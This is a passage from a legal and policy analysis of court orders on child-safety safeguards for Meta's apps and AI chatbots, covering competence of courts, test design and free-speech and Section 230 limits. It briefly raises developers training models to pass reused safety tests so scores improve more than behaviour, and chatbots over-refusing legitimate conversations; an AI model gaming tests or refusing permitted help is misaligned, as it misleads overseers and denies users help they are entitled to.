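A monthly limit is easy to measure but does little to prevent binges. A teenager could spend 15 hours a day on Instagram for six days and then have no access for the rest of the month. The states' settlement instead sets a daily limit, closes the apps at night and exempts messages. Biedscheid's order has no nightly closure and no stated exception for messages, so a teenager who has used up the 90 hours might be unable to contact friends on Instagram. It also doesn't let parents extend the limit.

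Meta must also hide like counts on posts from minors unless a parent agrees to show them. It must stop notifications from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. and during school hours. The judge reasoned that like counts and notifications can change without affecting what people post or see.

He treated autoplay, infinite scroll and recommendation algorithms differently. He agreed that they contribute to compulsive use, and that recommendations can draw teenagers deeper into harmful material. But Meta's competitors use them too, and none of them was in court. If Instagram alone gave up infinite scroll, teenagers might move to TikTok, and Meta would lose business without much benefit to anyone. He also saw a risk of conflict with free speech and with Section 230, the federal law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post.

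The judge's argument about competitors has some merit, but he did not apply it consistently. A 90-hour limit that covers only Meta could also send teenagers to TikTok, and he ordered it anyway. Conditional limits like those in the states' settlement were another way to deal with this problem.

Meta has to explain the risks of these features instead of changing them. It must show teenagers a banner with links to safety information at least once a week, and show new teenage users an information screen every day for their first 30 days. The state can edit and approve both. Many teenagers will presumably dismiss the screens as quickly as they can, and the order does not require Meta to measure whether anyone reads them.

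Sophia Choukas-Bradley, a psychologist at the University of Pittsburgh, supported the rules on likes and adult contact but was disappointed that the judge left autoplay and scrolling alone. Sonia Livingstone of the London School of Economics said it was unclear which features do the most harm, because their combination is what affects children. Both spoke to Huamani and Schuettler (2026) for *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*. If Livingstone is right, it will be hard to predict the effect of an order that removes some features and keeps others.

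### Two sentences about chatbots

The judge ordered Meta to "prohibit and prevent" New Mexico users under 18 from having "romantic or sexualized interactions" with its AI chatbots. Meta must also prevent adults in the state from using a chatbot in a way that "simulates or discusses" a sexualized or romantic interaction with someone under 18.

The first part would cover a 15-year-old who flirts with a chatbot, and the second would cover an adult who asks a chatbot to play a 15-year-old girlfriend. Neither part covers suicide, self-harm or emotional dependence, the main concerns of the families suing OpenAI and Character.AI.

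The word "prevent" allows no failures, and neither does the Raines' demand for refusals that users cannot circumvent. The order prescribes no test, error rate or particular safeguard. Compliance also depends on knowing who is under 18, which the judge had just found to be difficult. His rule on notifications covers "known or estimated" accounts of minors, so Meta can rely on its estimates, but the chatbot rule has no such qualification. Under a literal reading, Meta violates the chatbot rule whenever a 16-year-old who has registered as an adult gets a flirtatious reply.

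The word "discusses" in the second part is a separate problem because, taken literally, it could stop a father from asking whether his 15-year-old daughter is old enough to date, or an adult from talking about abuse she suffered as a child. Biedscheid surely didn't intend this, but a cautious developer might block these conversations anyway, since the order penalizes harmful responses and sets no limit on unnecessary refusals. A drafter could have avoided much of the problem by banning sexual or romantic role-play and expressly allowing advice, education and support for victims.

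It is also unclear which chatbots the order covers. The judge found that WhatsApp did not contribute to the nuisance and wrote that his orders do not apply to it. Meta offers its AI assistant there too, so a teenager might be able to have the same conversation in WhatsApp without Meta violating the order.

### The evidence behind the chatbot order

Only four of the judgment's 201 numbered paragraphs mention chatbots, and only one of them, finding 33, cites evidence. Brian Levine, an expert on online child exploitation, testified that adults and adolescents can misuse Meta's chatbots for sexualized interactions, and that this is dangerous for minors. The finding cites about eight pages of the trial transcript.

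The later paragraphs add an argument but no further evidence. Meta had spent much of the trial describing how teenagers get around its safety tools. Yet Biedscheid wrote that the company expressed "exasperated surprise" that people were not using chatbots as instructed. He concluded that such misuse was "reasonably expected".

This is a fair point about foreseeability, and it suggests that Meta disputed its responsibility for the misuse more than whether the misuse occurred. But the judge made no finding about how often the misuse happens, how many New Mexico teenagers it affects, or how well Meta's existing safeguards work. He also didn't explain how much chatbots contribute to the public nuisance. The transcript may contain more, but he did not cite it.

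The thin record gives Meta an argument on appeal. It also helps explain the loose wording, because the judge had not seen test conversations and error rates that could have served as the basis for a standard. But few people would defend sexual role-play between a chatbot and a child, and a court may not need extensive evidence to forbid it. The case for a broader term, such as one covering every discussion of romance, is much weaker.

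### Who checks

The state wanted a monitor who could investigate Meta's internal systems, receive confidential reports from its employees and publish findings. According to techyes, the monitor could also have lowered the 99 percent standard for detecting abuse material. Biedscheid objected that an ordinary pollution monitor measures known pollutants against set limits, while the state's monitor would have chosen the pollutants and the limits and could have told the factory what to make.

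That is a good reason to narrow the monitor's job, but a weaker one for having no monitor. The judge said he had tried to write "objective, identifiable requirements" that would make a monitor unnecessary, and many of his terms fit that description. Anyone with a teenager's account can see whether likes are hidden or notifications arrive at midnight. But no outsider can check Meta's detection rate, and a requirement to "continue improving" its age estimates is hardly objective.

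Meta must file public reports on its compliance every June 30 and December 31. This is more open than the opioid settlement, whose monitor reports privately, but Meta writes the reports itself. Brooke Istook of the advocacy group Heat Initiative welcomed the prospect of someone official "checking the homework of these companies". For now the state does most of the checking. It can ask its own agencies or outside experts to help, and it can take violations to court. The judge may appoint a monitor for a particular term if the two sides keep fighting over it.

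The state could test the chatbots by posing as a teenager, as its investigators did in 2023. It had asked the court to make Meta restore its undercover accounts, but Biedscheid's order doesn't mention them. An explicit right to run test accounts would have put little burden on Meta and made the chatbot rule much easier to enforce.

Meta also has to work out who is in New Mexico. Peter Ormerod, a law professor at Villanova University, told Huamani and Schuettler that Meta could use the location of a person's internet address, which "works reasonably well enough". A teenager can disguise that location with a virtual private network, though probably few will bother unless they reach the 90-hour limit.

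### What has happened since

Meta said it would appeal. Later in August it asked to post a $1.8 billion bond, almost twice what it owes, to stop the state from collecting the money in the meantime, according to Searchlight New Mexico. As of August 26, it had not filed the appeal. By early December, neither a ruling on the bond nor a compliance report appears to have become public. The first report is due on December 31.

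The five-year period pauses during an appeal if Meta posts a bond. Biedscheid did not specify whether Meta must follow the orders during that pause. If it does not have to, and the appeal takes two years, a teenager who was 16 at the judgment will be an adult before the protections begin. Torrez wants Meta to pay immediately, even while the two sides argue over the changes to its apps.

State legislators asked whether New Mexico would have been better off in the larger settlement. The attorney general's office answered that it had won more than eight times as much money per resident, as well as a chatbot ban that the other states lack. But Meta has not paid that money and may persuade a higher court to reduce it, while the settlement ended the other states' case without the risk of an appeal. Meta has promised the settlement's protections only to the states that signed, but Steven Perfrement,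 a lawyer for New Mexico, expected the company to extend them there too, because it is hard to run different versions of an app in neighboring states.

Torrez was drafting two bills with state lawmakers, according to Fortune (2026), and his office wants one of them to make age verification mandatory. The New Mexico Department of Justice's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026), a briefing for legislators, attributes the judge's refusal to order it to "judicial restraint" but leaves out his main legal reason, which concerned COPPA. If the judge is right about COPPA, a state law that requires the same checks could face the same federal obstacle.

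## Can judges specify technical safeguards competently?

Judge Biedscheid ordered Meta to improve a detection rate that he never defined, and to "prevent" certain chatbot conversations without naming a test. Legal scholars have argued since the 1970s that even a careful judge with good lawyers would make some mistakes of this kind because of the way courts work, though Biedscheid may only have needed better help.

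### Problems shaped like a spider web

Lon Fuller, a legal philosopher at Harvard, distinguished courts from legislatures and markets by the guaranteed chance they give each side to present proofs and reasoned arguments to a judge who must listen. In *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication* (1978), he argued that a task suits a court only if that chance remains meaningful.

It means little in what he called a polycentric task, where every part affects every other. He compared such a task to a spider web, where a pull on one strand shifts the tension everywhere and pulling twice as hard produces a new pattern instead of doubling the old one. One of his examples was a collector who left her paintings to two museums "in equal shares". If one museum gets the Renoir, it may care less about the Cézanne and more about something else, so neither side can argue sensibly about one painting at a time.

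In another of his examples, this one about safety, a court finds a railway negligent for not building an underpass at a crossing where someone was hurt. If that crossing is like all the others, the ruling in effect covers the whole line. Blasting that many tunnels might kill more people than the underpasses would save, and the workers at risk are not in court.

An order about a chatbot can have the same flaw. If a judge tells a developer to make its model refuse questions about overdoses, the retrained model may also refuse a nurse who asks about a maximum dose or a parent whose toddler has swallowed some pills, and they are not in court either. Some users will move to a chatbot with fewer safeguards.

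Fuller treated the limit on what courts can decide as a matter of degree. He wrote that nearly every case has some polycentric elements, and that courts can handle them if they reinterpret earlier rulings as new problems appear. He thought only management and contract suited problems that were too polycentric for courts. His argument therefore has less force against consent judgments, which are partly contracts, but keeps its full force against litigated orders. However, a contract reflects only the interests of the people who negotiate it, and no pharmacy patients helped negotiate the opioid settlement.

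### What courts find out, and what they miss

In *Courts and Social Policy* (1977), Donald Horowitz, a lawyer and social scientist, examined policies that courts had made. He argued that courts are good at establishing what happened between two parties but much worse at learning how people in general behave, which is what a rule for the future depends on. He added that courts take up problems piecemeal, cannot choose which cases arrive, and have no routine way of checking whether a policy worked.

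One of his cases concerned elementary schools in Washington, D.C. In 1971 a federal judge ordered the city to keep each school's per-pupil spending on teachers within 5 percent of the average. Officials complied largely by moving specialist teachers, such as music teachers, between schools. Compliance was easy to check, but a school could comply without improving its teaching.

The Raines' case raises both kinds of question. A court can learn from the logs what ChatGPT wrote to Adam and what OpenAI's systems recorded about him, but not how many other teenagers would stop confiding in a chatbot that ends the conversation, or whom they would talk to instead. The judge also sees a conversation that ended in a death, but none of those in which the same model may have persuaded someone to call for help. A judge could ask for a random sample of conversations, but an ordinary trial doesn't require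 one.

### Judges who don't work alone

Abram Chayes, who had read Fuller's article in manuscript, answered it in *The Role of the Judge in Public Law Litigation* (1976). He found that judges in lawsuits over schools, prisons and mental hospitals rarely wrote complex orders themselves. They asked the parties to agree on an order, or asked one side to draft it. That side was often the defendant, because perhaps no one else had both the technical background and a detailed knowledge of the institution. If the talks failed, judges turned to outside experts and advisory committees.

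Chayes also thought that courts might be better at gathering facts than their critics assumed, because each side has a strong reason to uncover what the other would rather leave out and to attack weak evidence. This applies well to technology companies. New Mexico's trial, for example, revealed Meta's internal test of how often Instagram recommended teenagers to "groomers", which no outside researcher could have run.

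He acknowledged that his evidence was impressionistic. He thought court-ordered redistricting had worked reasonably well, school desegregation had produced mixed results, and some attempts to manage state institutions might prove to be thorough failures. Redistricting may have gone better partly because anyone can check the population of each district.

A higher court can also strike down a workable order for reasons unrelated to its quality. In Philadelphia, residents who had sued over police brutality negotiated a new complaint procedure with the police department. It took effect during the appeal, and many people welcomed it. The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the order in 1976, partly because it found that 19 proven incidents did not justify an order about how the whole department handled complaints.

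By the 2000s the orders had changed. In *Destabilization Rights*, Sabel and Simon (2004) contrasted the older type, a single comprehensive document that dictated procedures and was hard to amend, with a newer type they called experimentalist. The newer type sets goals and lets the institution choose its methods. Results are measured against the institution's own commitments and against similar institutions, and the parties revise both the goals and the measurements as they learn. *Courts As Institutional Reformers* (2017) describes the same shift, from highly specific directives to "framework" decrees.

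This is a good answer to part of Fuller's argument. A judge does not have to predict all of an order's effects if the order requires someone to measure them and adjust. Such an order also provides the later check that Horowitz found missing. But Sabel and Simon admitted that their optimism rested on "casual observation", and they were writing about public agencies. A school district can compare itself with hundreds of others, whereas only a few companies build the most capable models, and they keep most of their test results private.

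Chatbots are easier for judges to compare in one respect, because outsiders can send the same test conversations to all of them. If three competitors fail 1 conversation in 1,000 and the defendant fails 1 in 50, a judge who doesn't know how to build a better safeguard can still see that one is possible.

### A glaucoma test for everyone

A comparison with competitors is no help if the whole industry is careless. That possibility worried the judges in a famous medical case.

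Barbara Helling first saw her eye doctors in 1959 for nearsightedness and later returned many times with problems they blamed on her contact lenses. In October 1968, one of them measured the pressure in her eyes for the first time. She was 32, and glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve, had left her with only a small patch of central vision.

Experts for both sides agreed that ophthalmologists did not routinely test patients under 40 for glaucoma. Thomas Carey, one of the doctors Barbara Helling sued, testified that about 1 in 25,000 people under 40 had the disease, compared with 2 to 3 percent of those over 40. The doctors won at trial, but in *Helling v. Carey* (1974) the Supreme Court of Washington held that they had been negligent as a matter of law, which left only the amount of damages to decide. The judges reasoned that the test was simple, cheap and harmless, and that an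 entire profession can lag behind. They wrote that "Courts must in the end say what is required," quoting a 1932 decision about tugboats without working radios.

Helling had sued for damages, not an injunction, but the court effectively prescribed a test for every eye doctor in the state. It did not work out how much work that would take. At Carey's rate, doctors have to test about 25,000 people under 40 to find one case of glaucoma. At five minutes each, that takes roughly 2,080 hours, or a year of one person's work.

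The judges also said nothing about false alarms. They wrote that the test left no room for judgment and would undoubtedly detect the disease, but raised pressure is only a warning sign. *New Perspectives on Glaucoma Screening* (1981) reports that about one in ten people with raised pressure have glaucoma, and it considers pressure tests justified for screening only alongside a test of the visual field. Among young people the share is presumably much lower. If 2 percent of them had raised pressure (an invented figure), doctors would have to send about 500 people for more tests to find one with glaucoma.

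Eye care changed after the Helling ruling. *Cost and quality implications of changes in tonometry use by optometrists* (Ruskiewicz, Godio and colleagues, 1983) found that pressure tests on patients under 40 increased at two optometry centers, in Pennsylvania and Maryland. Other published work suggested that the same thing had happened nationwide. Ruskiewicz and colleagues warned that the extra tests might raise costs without strong evidence of better care. The timing doesn't prove that the ruling caused the increase, and neither state had to follow a Washington court. But Optometric Management's *Top Triggers for Malpractice Suits* lists Helling's case as one of two that changed the standard of eye care more than anything the professions did themselves.

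The rule was also hard to undo. *Physicians and Surgeons* (Peizer, 1975) explains that Washington's legislature passed a statute in 1975 to restore the old standard, under which doctors were judged by what their profession normally did. Four years later, in *Gates v. Jensen*, the state's supreme court held that its rule had survived the statute.

It is still unclear whether the judges were wrong about the medicine. *Glaucoma Screening* (2013), from the USPSTF, the expert panel that advises American doctors on preventive care, found inadequate evidence that screening saves anyone's sight. By contrast, Review Education Group's *IOP Screening Under 40 Cheap and Effective* reports a study of patients aged 18 to 40 at an eye hospital in India. Pressure tests identified 1 in 535 as having glaucoma or being at risk of it, at a cost of $8 per diagnosed patient. However, people who go to an eye hospital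 are more likely than others to have eye disease, and many people "at risk" will never lose their sight. But Helling was also a patient at an eye clinic, so the court's rule may suit clinics better than one would expect from the 1-in-25,000 figure.

### A security order that nobody could enforce

In the second case, the government avoided prescribing anything. LabMD was a cancer-testing laboratory. Around 2005, someone violated company policy by installing the music-sharing program LimeWire on the billing manager's computer. The program exposed a file with the names, Social Security numbers and other details of 9,300 people. A security firm, Tiversa, downloaded the file in 2008 and tried to sell LabMD its services. LabMD refused, and the file later reached the FTC.

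In 2016 the FTC ordered LabMD to set up a "reasonable" data-security program and maintain it for 20 years. The company had to assess its risks, design reasonable safeguards, oversee its vendors and adjust the program after testing, according to the National Law Review's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates FTC LabMD Order, Does Not Challenge FTC Authority*. A security engineer would find this list sensible, and nobody in 2016 could know which specific safeguards a laboratory would need in 2036.

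In *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2018), the Eleventh Circuit threw out the FTC's data security order against LabMD. The judges assumed for the sake of argument that LabMD had broken the law, and objected only to the remedy. They wrote that the order demanded a complete overhaul of LabMD's data security program but contained "precious little about how this is to be accomplished" (quoted in Bloomberg Law's *In Bellwether Data Security Case, 11th Cir. Rejects FTC Order*, 2018).

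Their main concern was enforcing the order. A court can punish a violation only on clear and convincing evidence, and as the Washington Legal Foundation (2018) explained, the FTC could never prove to that standard that a practice was unreasonable. If the FTC's expert testified that the program needed a certain safeguard and LabMD's expert disagreed, the order would give the judge no way to choose between them. If the judge chose anyway, and did so again in the next dispute, the court would end up managing LabMD's security one hearing at a time.

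The Eleventh Circuit thought a narrow order against unauthorized programs on employees' computers would have been easy to enforce. A ban on LimeWire alone would have been even clearer, but it would have been useless because LimeWire had shut down in 2010.

A precise rule may be wrong, as the glaucoma rule may have been, or out of date, as a LimeWire ban would have been, but a flexible rule may be impossible to enforce. Companies often accept flexible terms in a settlement, so nobody appeals. Facebook's 2012 order, for example, required a "comprehensive privacy program" with reasonable controls, in language much like LabMD's. But a company's agreement to a vague term doesn't make a violation easier to prove.

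The FTC's order against LabMD failed because it specified neither a method nor a result. The FTC could have left the methods open and required a result, such as repairing known security flaws within a set number of days. It would then have had to defend that number, and a judge would need help evaluating it.

### Help for the judge

A federal judge can appoint a neutral expert, whom both sides may question. Judges seldom do, partly because they expect the parties to supply the evidence. In AI cases, neutral experts may be hard to find. A ban on recent employees of the company and its competitors, like the one for Microsoft's Technical Committee, would exclude many of the people who know how the largest models work. A single expert may also present one side of an open scientific question as settled.

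A special master, whom the judge appoints to handle part of a case, such as drafting an order or supervising compliance, has a larger role. Special masters drafted the plan to desegregate Boston's schools. A master has more time than a judge to learn the subject, but the judge can't hand over the decision itself. In 1997 a federal judge asked the law professor Lawrence Lessig to work out the facts and the law in an earlier dispute with Microsoft, and an appeals court canceled the appointment the next year. Chayes noticed that masters and experts often end up mediating between the parties or settling disputes, so someone neither side chose gains a good deal of power.

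A technical committee includes several experts and can test the product itself, but it works slowly. If a committee needs a year to agree on how to test a chatbot, and the developer releases a new model every three months, the method may no longer suit the current model when testing begins.

A pilot period, in which the company tries a safeguard on some users before the judge makes it permanent, is useful for finding annoying side effects but poor for measuring rare harms. Suppose a developer tries a new suicide safeguard on 50,000 older teenagers for two months. About 10 in 100,000 Americans of that age die by suicide in a year, so without the safeguard the expected number of deaths during the pilot would be 50,000 × 0.0001 × 1/6, or less than one. The pilot therefore couldn't detect the effect of even a safeguard that prevented half of all such deaths. It would have to count something more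 common, such as how many users call a crisis line after seeing the number, and someone would have to argue that more calls predict fewer deaths.

Scheduled revision lets the parties change the terms on fixed dates without first proving that circumstances have changed, which *Rufo* would otherwise require. The drafter has to decide what happens if the parties can't agree. Whether the old term stays in force or lapses, the side that prefers that outcome has a reason to stall. Letting the judge decide avoids this problem but again raises the question of competence, though the question is easier by then because the judge has some results to look at.

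### What survives a new model

Suppose a court enters an order about self-harm in January, and the developer replaces the model in April, July and October.

| Kind of term | What stays measurable | What the company can satisfy on paper | What goes stale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribed feature: end the conversation and show a crisis line | Whether the feature is there | A trigger that catches only obvious wording | The feature itself, if the product changes or a better response appears |
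| Performance standard: at most 5 failures in 5,000 test requests | The failure rate on the test | A model trained to pass that particular test | The test conversations |
| Process duty: test before release and give an auditor the results | Whether the tests took place and when | A careful report on a model that the company releases anyway | Little, unless the order describes the tests too closely |

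The prescribed feature survives retraining best if it sits in the software around the model, because engineers can leave that software unchanged when the model changes. But the feature may stop fitting the product. A rule about ending conversations has no obvious meaning for an agent that works overnight for a user. The April model might also be good at keeping a desperate person talking until help arrives, but the order would still require it to end the conversation.

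A performance standard adapts better, since it applies to whatever model the developer releases, but its test becomes less reliable when reused. Once the developer has seen the test conversations, it can train the next model on similar ones, deliberately or not, and the score will improve more than the behavior does. An outsider therefore has to write new conversations each time. If the new set happens to be harder, the model will look worse than it is. The tester can correct for this by running the previous model on the new set too, so the order should require the developer to keep old models available.

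Chance causes another problem, which a judge could easily overlook. Imagine a model that supplies a suicide method in exactly 1 of every 1,000 requests on average. In a test of 5,000 requests it will fail 5 times on average, which is the limit in the table. But the count will vary, and by the usual formula for rare events (the Poisson distribution) the chance of 6 or more failures is

1 − e⁻⁵ × (1 + 5 + 5²/2 + 5³/6 + 5⁴/24 + 5⁵/120) ≈ 38 percent

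With four tests a year, this model would exceed the limit on at least one test in about 86 percent of years, even though its behavior never changed. To pass a single test 95 percent of the time, the model would need a true failure rate of about half the limit. The drafter can allow for this by using a larger test or by giving the company a second test before any penalty applies. Both sides' statisticians would know about this problem, so a judge who circulates a draft order is likely to hear about it.

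A requirement to follow a process, such as an audit, goes out of date more slowly than other kinds of requirement, but it can still be badly timed. If a developer releases four models in a year, a yearly audit would examine only one of them, and the developer might replace that model before the report arrives. The requirement should therefore apply to each release, and the order has to define "release" so that the developer can't avoid an audit by splitting a large change into many small updates.

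The three types can make up for one another's weaknesses. An order could require the crisis feature now, require testing of every release, and let the developer drop the feature once another response does at least as well on the same test. Anthropic's agreement with the music publishers works a little like this, though it recorded no baseline.

### Judging a failure and designing the fix

Judges are reasonably well placed to decide whether a safeguard failed, but poorly placed to design its replacement. Medical malpractice law makes a similar distinction. Courts usually defer to the profession because, as Peizer put it, laypeople mostly can't evaluate a doctor's technical skill. But when a surgeon leaves a sponge inside a patient, jurors can find negligence without knowing how to operate, even if the surgeon followed normal practice.

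Some AI failures are obvious even to a judge without technical expertise. If OpenAI restored the account of a man whom its own systems had flagged for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity, as Jane Doe alleges, a judge doesn't need to understand machine learning to ask why. Other failures are less obvious. One terrible reply among millions proves that the safeguard failed in that conversation, but not that the company was careless or that a better safeguard existed. To decide those questions, the court needs a failure rate and something to compare it with. It can order the company to hand over logs and let both sides' experts test the model, which is the kind of fact-finding that Chayes thought courts did well.

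Fuller and Horowitz are mostly right about new safeguards, which require predictions about millions of people who are not in court. The developer should write the first proposal, since it knows the system best, and the plaintiffs' experts should be able to test it before the judge decides. The developer may propose too little, and Biedscheid adopted Meta's plan on age checks even though he considered it insufficient. A judge with test results for two competing proposals would have a better basis for rejecting the weaker one.

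There are exceptions, and a separate opinion in Helling's case offers a way to find them. Justice Robert Utter doubted that judges without medical training could call the doctors careless, but he would still have made them pay. He reasoned that the test was simple and harmless, its results were definitive, early treatment worked, and the damage was otherwise permanent. He was wrong that the results were definitive, which is why a judge should always ask about false alarms. Showing a crisis number when someone mentions suicide comes close to meeting his conditions, because a mistake takes only a few seconds of the user's time. Locking the person's account doesn't meet them, since it could cut off someone who needs help.

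If the developer keeps proposing safeguards that fail, a judge can still order it to switch off the dangerous function for the users at risk until a replacement passes the test. The FTC did something similar when it banned Rite Aid from using facial recognition for five years. Such an order takes little technical skill to write, and compliance is easy to check. But it also deprives people of something they may value, so it is much better suited to switching off a flirtatious character for teenagers than a general assistant they use for homework.

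## Do free speech and federal law limit what a court can order?

A judge may lack the legal power to order the safeguard that would work best. In August 2026 Judge Biedscheid ruled that Section 230, which protects platforms from liability for users' posts, did not shield Meta from New Mexico's nuisance claim. He then refused to order changes to infinite scroll or recommendations, partly because he feared violating Section 230 and the First Amendment's protection of speech. So a company that loses a case can still use both laws to resist particular terms of the order.

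### Is a chatbot's answer speech?

The leading ruling comes from Megan Garcia's suit against Character.AI. The company asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the suit, arguing mainly that the First Amendment barred every claim and that its app was not a product. She rejected both arguments, at least for now, in the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025).

Conway did accept part of the company's case. A chatbot is not a person and has no constitutional rights, but its users have a right to receive speech, and she agreed that Character.AI could defend that right for them. She compared the company to a beer vendor the U.S. Supreme Court had allowed to challenge a law on behalf of young male customers.

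The users' right matters only if a chatbot's output is speech. Conway wrote that she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech". Character.AI had compared its characters to those in video games, which the First Amendment protects, but Conway found that it had not explained how the two were alike. She relied on a 2024 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who asked whether any human has made an expressive choice when a company leaves a decision to a language model.

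Her heading includes the qualifier "at this stage", which Goldman also noticed in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*. She could have decided differently with more evidence, but the parties settled. The free-speech group FIRE supported an early appeal in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), which describes AI as a pervasive tool for communication and finding information.

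The ruling probably won't settle the question. If a state banned chatbots from criticizing its governor, almost everyone would call it censorship, which is hard to explain if a chatbot's answers are never speech. The answer to Barrett's question is also less favorable to plaintiffs when a developer has written detailed rules about what its model should say. The Raines rely on OpenAI's rules to show that people at the company chose how ChatGPT would respond, and OpenAI could cite the same rules as evidence of human expression. But even if output is speech, the developer can still be liable for some of it, as people are for fraud and defamation.

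Conway also had to decide whether the app was a product, because Florida's strict liability for defects covers only products. Courts rarely treat words or ideas as products, but a Florida court had treated Lyft's app as a product when a plaintiff blamed its distracting design for a car crash. Conway let Garcia's product claims proceed to the extent that they concerned defects in the app and not the ideas in it. The alleged defects included missing age checks, characters with human mannerisms, and no way to report problems or exclude indecent content.

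The last item shows how hard the line is to draw, because the mannerisms included stuttering and sounds such as "Uhm", which are part of what the chatbot writes. Conway also reasoned that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects", but one could argue that about almost any bad answer.

Later rulings haven't settled the question. In October 2026 OpenAI was using a First Amendment defense against a lawsuit by the widow of a man killed in a mass shooting at Florida State University, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. The closest decisions concern social media, and they are split. In August 2026 Judge Edward Davila refused to block a California law that requires parental consent before platforms show minors addictive feeds. EPIC (2026), which supported the state, described this as a ruling that such features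 are not protected speech. But federal courts struck down duties of care in two Arkansas laws, partly on First Amendment grounds, according to ICLE (2026), a research center that opposes treating app features as defective products.

### Banning words before anyone writes them

A prior restraint is an official order that forbids speech in advance. Courts presume such orders are unconstitutional because an injunction can keep speech from ever reaching the public, while damages punish speech only after it has.

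In the classic case, *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court overturned an order that had shut down a Minneapolis newspaper as a public nuisance. The paper had accused officials of protecting gangsters, and a 1920s Minnesota law let judges close "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspapers. But in *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), the Court allowed New York to close an adult bookstore as a nuisance, because the state's complaint was about prostitution on the premises, not the books.

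A chatbot writes a new answer each time, so a ban on a type of answer always covers text that doesn't exist yet. Some of these bans are still legal. California's supreme court held in 2007 that a judge may forbid someone to repeat statements that a trial has found defamatory. An order issued before a trial is legally much riskier. The Hamburg court banned Grok's false claim about Campact within weeks, but an American judge would probably have had to wait for a trial. Florida's request for a temporary injunction on how ChatGPT talks carries the same risk, because the order would come before a trial.

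It therefore matters a lot whether a term controls how a product works or what its output may contain. The ratings below are based on the assumption that output counts as speech. They are rough guesses because courts have ruled on few terms like these.

| Possible term | What it controls | Likely free-speech difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Test each model and give an auditor the results | The company's procedures | Low |
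| Show a crisis line | One added factual message | Low |
| Check users' ages | Access | Medium; the Supreme Court allowed such checks for pornographic sites in 2025, but chatbots discuss everything |
| Close minors' accounts at night | Access at certain hours | Medium; it affects every topic equally but blocks a lot of lawful speech |
| Give no suicide methods | One narrow kind of answer | Medium |
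| Have no romantic conversations with minors | A subject | Medium for sexual role-play, high for any discussion of romance |
| Never use the first person | The style of every answer | High |

A Minnesota case gives some guidance on orders about suicide. William Melchert-Dinkel, a former nurse, posed online as a suicidal woman and urged people to kill themselves. In 2014 the state's supreme court struck down the parts of a law that banned encouraging or advising suicide, but upheld the ban on assisting it, even when the assistance consists only of words. On that reasoning, an order that bars an AI system from giving a particular user a suicide method is safer from a free speech challenge than one that bars "encouraging" suicide, and compliance is also easier to test.

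Biedscheid considered the First Amendment carefully when he dealt with feeds, but his order on Meta's chatbots contains no speech analysis. This omission matters most for the ban on anything that "discusses" a minor's romance.

### Section 230 and text that a model writes itself

The New Mexico First Judicial District Court applied a three-part test for immunity under Section 230, which Congress passed in 1996. Under that test, a company is immune if it provides an interactive computer service, the claim treats it as the publisher or speaker of information, and that information came from someone else. For example, if someone lies about you on Facebook, you can sue that person but usually not Meta.

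Plaintiffs avoid this by suing over design. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), which Biedscheid followed, an appeals court held that Section 230 did not protect Snapchat from a suit over its "Speed Filter". The plaintiffs claimed that the filter and the app's system of rewards together encouraged dangerous behavior, so their case didn't depend on a user's post. The New Mexico Department of Justice took the same approach in its complaint, targeting Meta's conduct in "designing and maintaining its products".

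This has worked well recently. Bloomberg Law's *California's TikTok Child Addiction Suit Gets Boost From Judge* (2026) reported that a California judge tentatively allowed the state's design claims against TikTok. After a Massachusetts ruling against Meta, Goldman (2026) remarked that with opinions like this, Congress no longer needs to repeal Section 230.

Critics reply that design and content can't be separated so neatly. In a Los Angeles trial, jurors awarded $6 million to a young woman known as K.G.M. after finding that the design of Instagram and YouTube, rather than the posts she saw, had harmed her. Calvert (2026), in *Why the Feel-Good K.G.M. Social Media Verdict is Troubling*, objects to this distinction. He has a point, since infinite scroll would keep few teenagers awake if the content were dull. But the objection applies less well to a notification at 2 a.m., which wakes people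 up regardless of its content.

A chatbot developer has a weaker claim to Section 230 protection because nobody else wrote the text. The law covers only information from another provider, and it defines a provider as anyone responsible for creating the information, even in part. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* calls chatbot output a grey area, because the user starts the conversation and the developer doesn't choose the particular answer. But a developer that trains the model and writes its instructions is surely responsible in part for creating that answer.

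Most of the people quoted on the question agree that Section 230 doesn't cover chatbot output. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested in a 2023 hearing that AI-written material "goes beyond picking, choosing, analyzing, or digesting content", according to GZERO Media's *Section 230 won't be a savior for generative AI*. Reason reported that Chris Cox, who co-wrote the law, also thinks it doesn't apply. But the lawyer Collin Walke told Fortune (2025) that courts would extend the protection "as far as possible". Senator Josh Hawley proposed a bill to rule that out, but Senator Ted Cruz blocked it.

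No court seems to have issued a final ruling protecting text that a model composed. Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) notes that judges have become more reluctant to apply Section 230 to generative AI, at least when a company asks for early dismissal. A developer would have a better argument if its chatbot only quoted a web page.

The two defenses also conflict, because a company that calls the output its own expression has trouble claiming that someone else provided it. In theory, a company that loses Section 230 protection this way should gain First Amendment protection, but Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* treats Davila's ruling as a sign that courts may not agree, and companies could lose on both defenses. In August 2026, Meta (2026) asked the U.S. Supreme Court to decide whether either law protects its editorial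 decisions about other people's posts. A win for Meta on Section 230 might not help OpenAI much, because ChatGPT's answers aren't other people's posts.

### Calvert's objection to nuisance law

Calvert's *Lessons from New Mexico* (October 2026) objects more broadly that public nuisance law is the wrong tool for changing a platform. He worries that states use it to pay for enormous cleanup efforts and to have judges redesign services whose business is speech. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which usually sides with business, adds that nuisance law traditionally dealt with land or near-criminal conduct, but plaintiffs now apply it to what companies say about lawful products.

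The states answer that they are regulating conduct. New Mexico argues in its briefing that Meta's own design choices and deceptive statements, "not user content", endangered children. Biedscheid added that nuisance law in New Mexico doesn't require a connection to land, citing a 1940 case in which the state's supreme court treated the unskilled practice of medicine as a nuisance. The day after the judgment, however, Attorney General Torrez complained that decades-old laws still limit his office (KANW, 2026).

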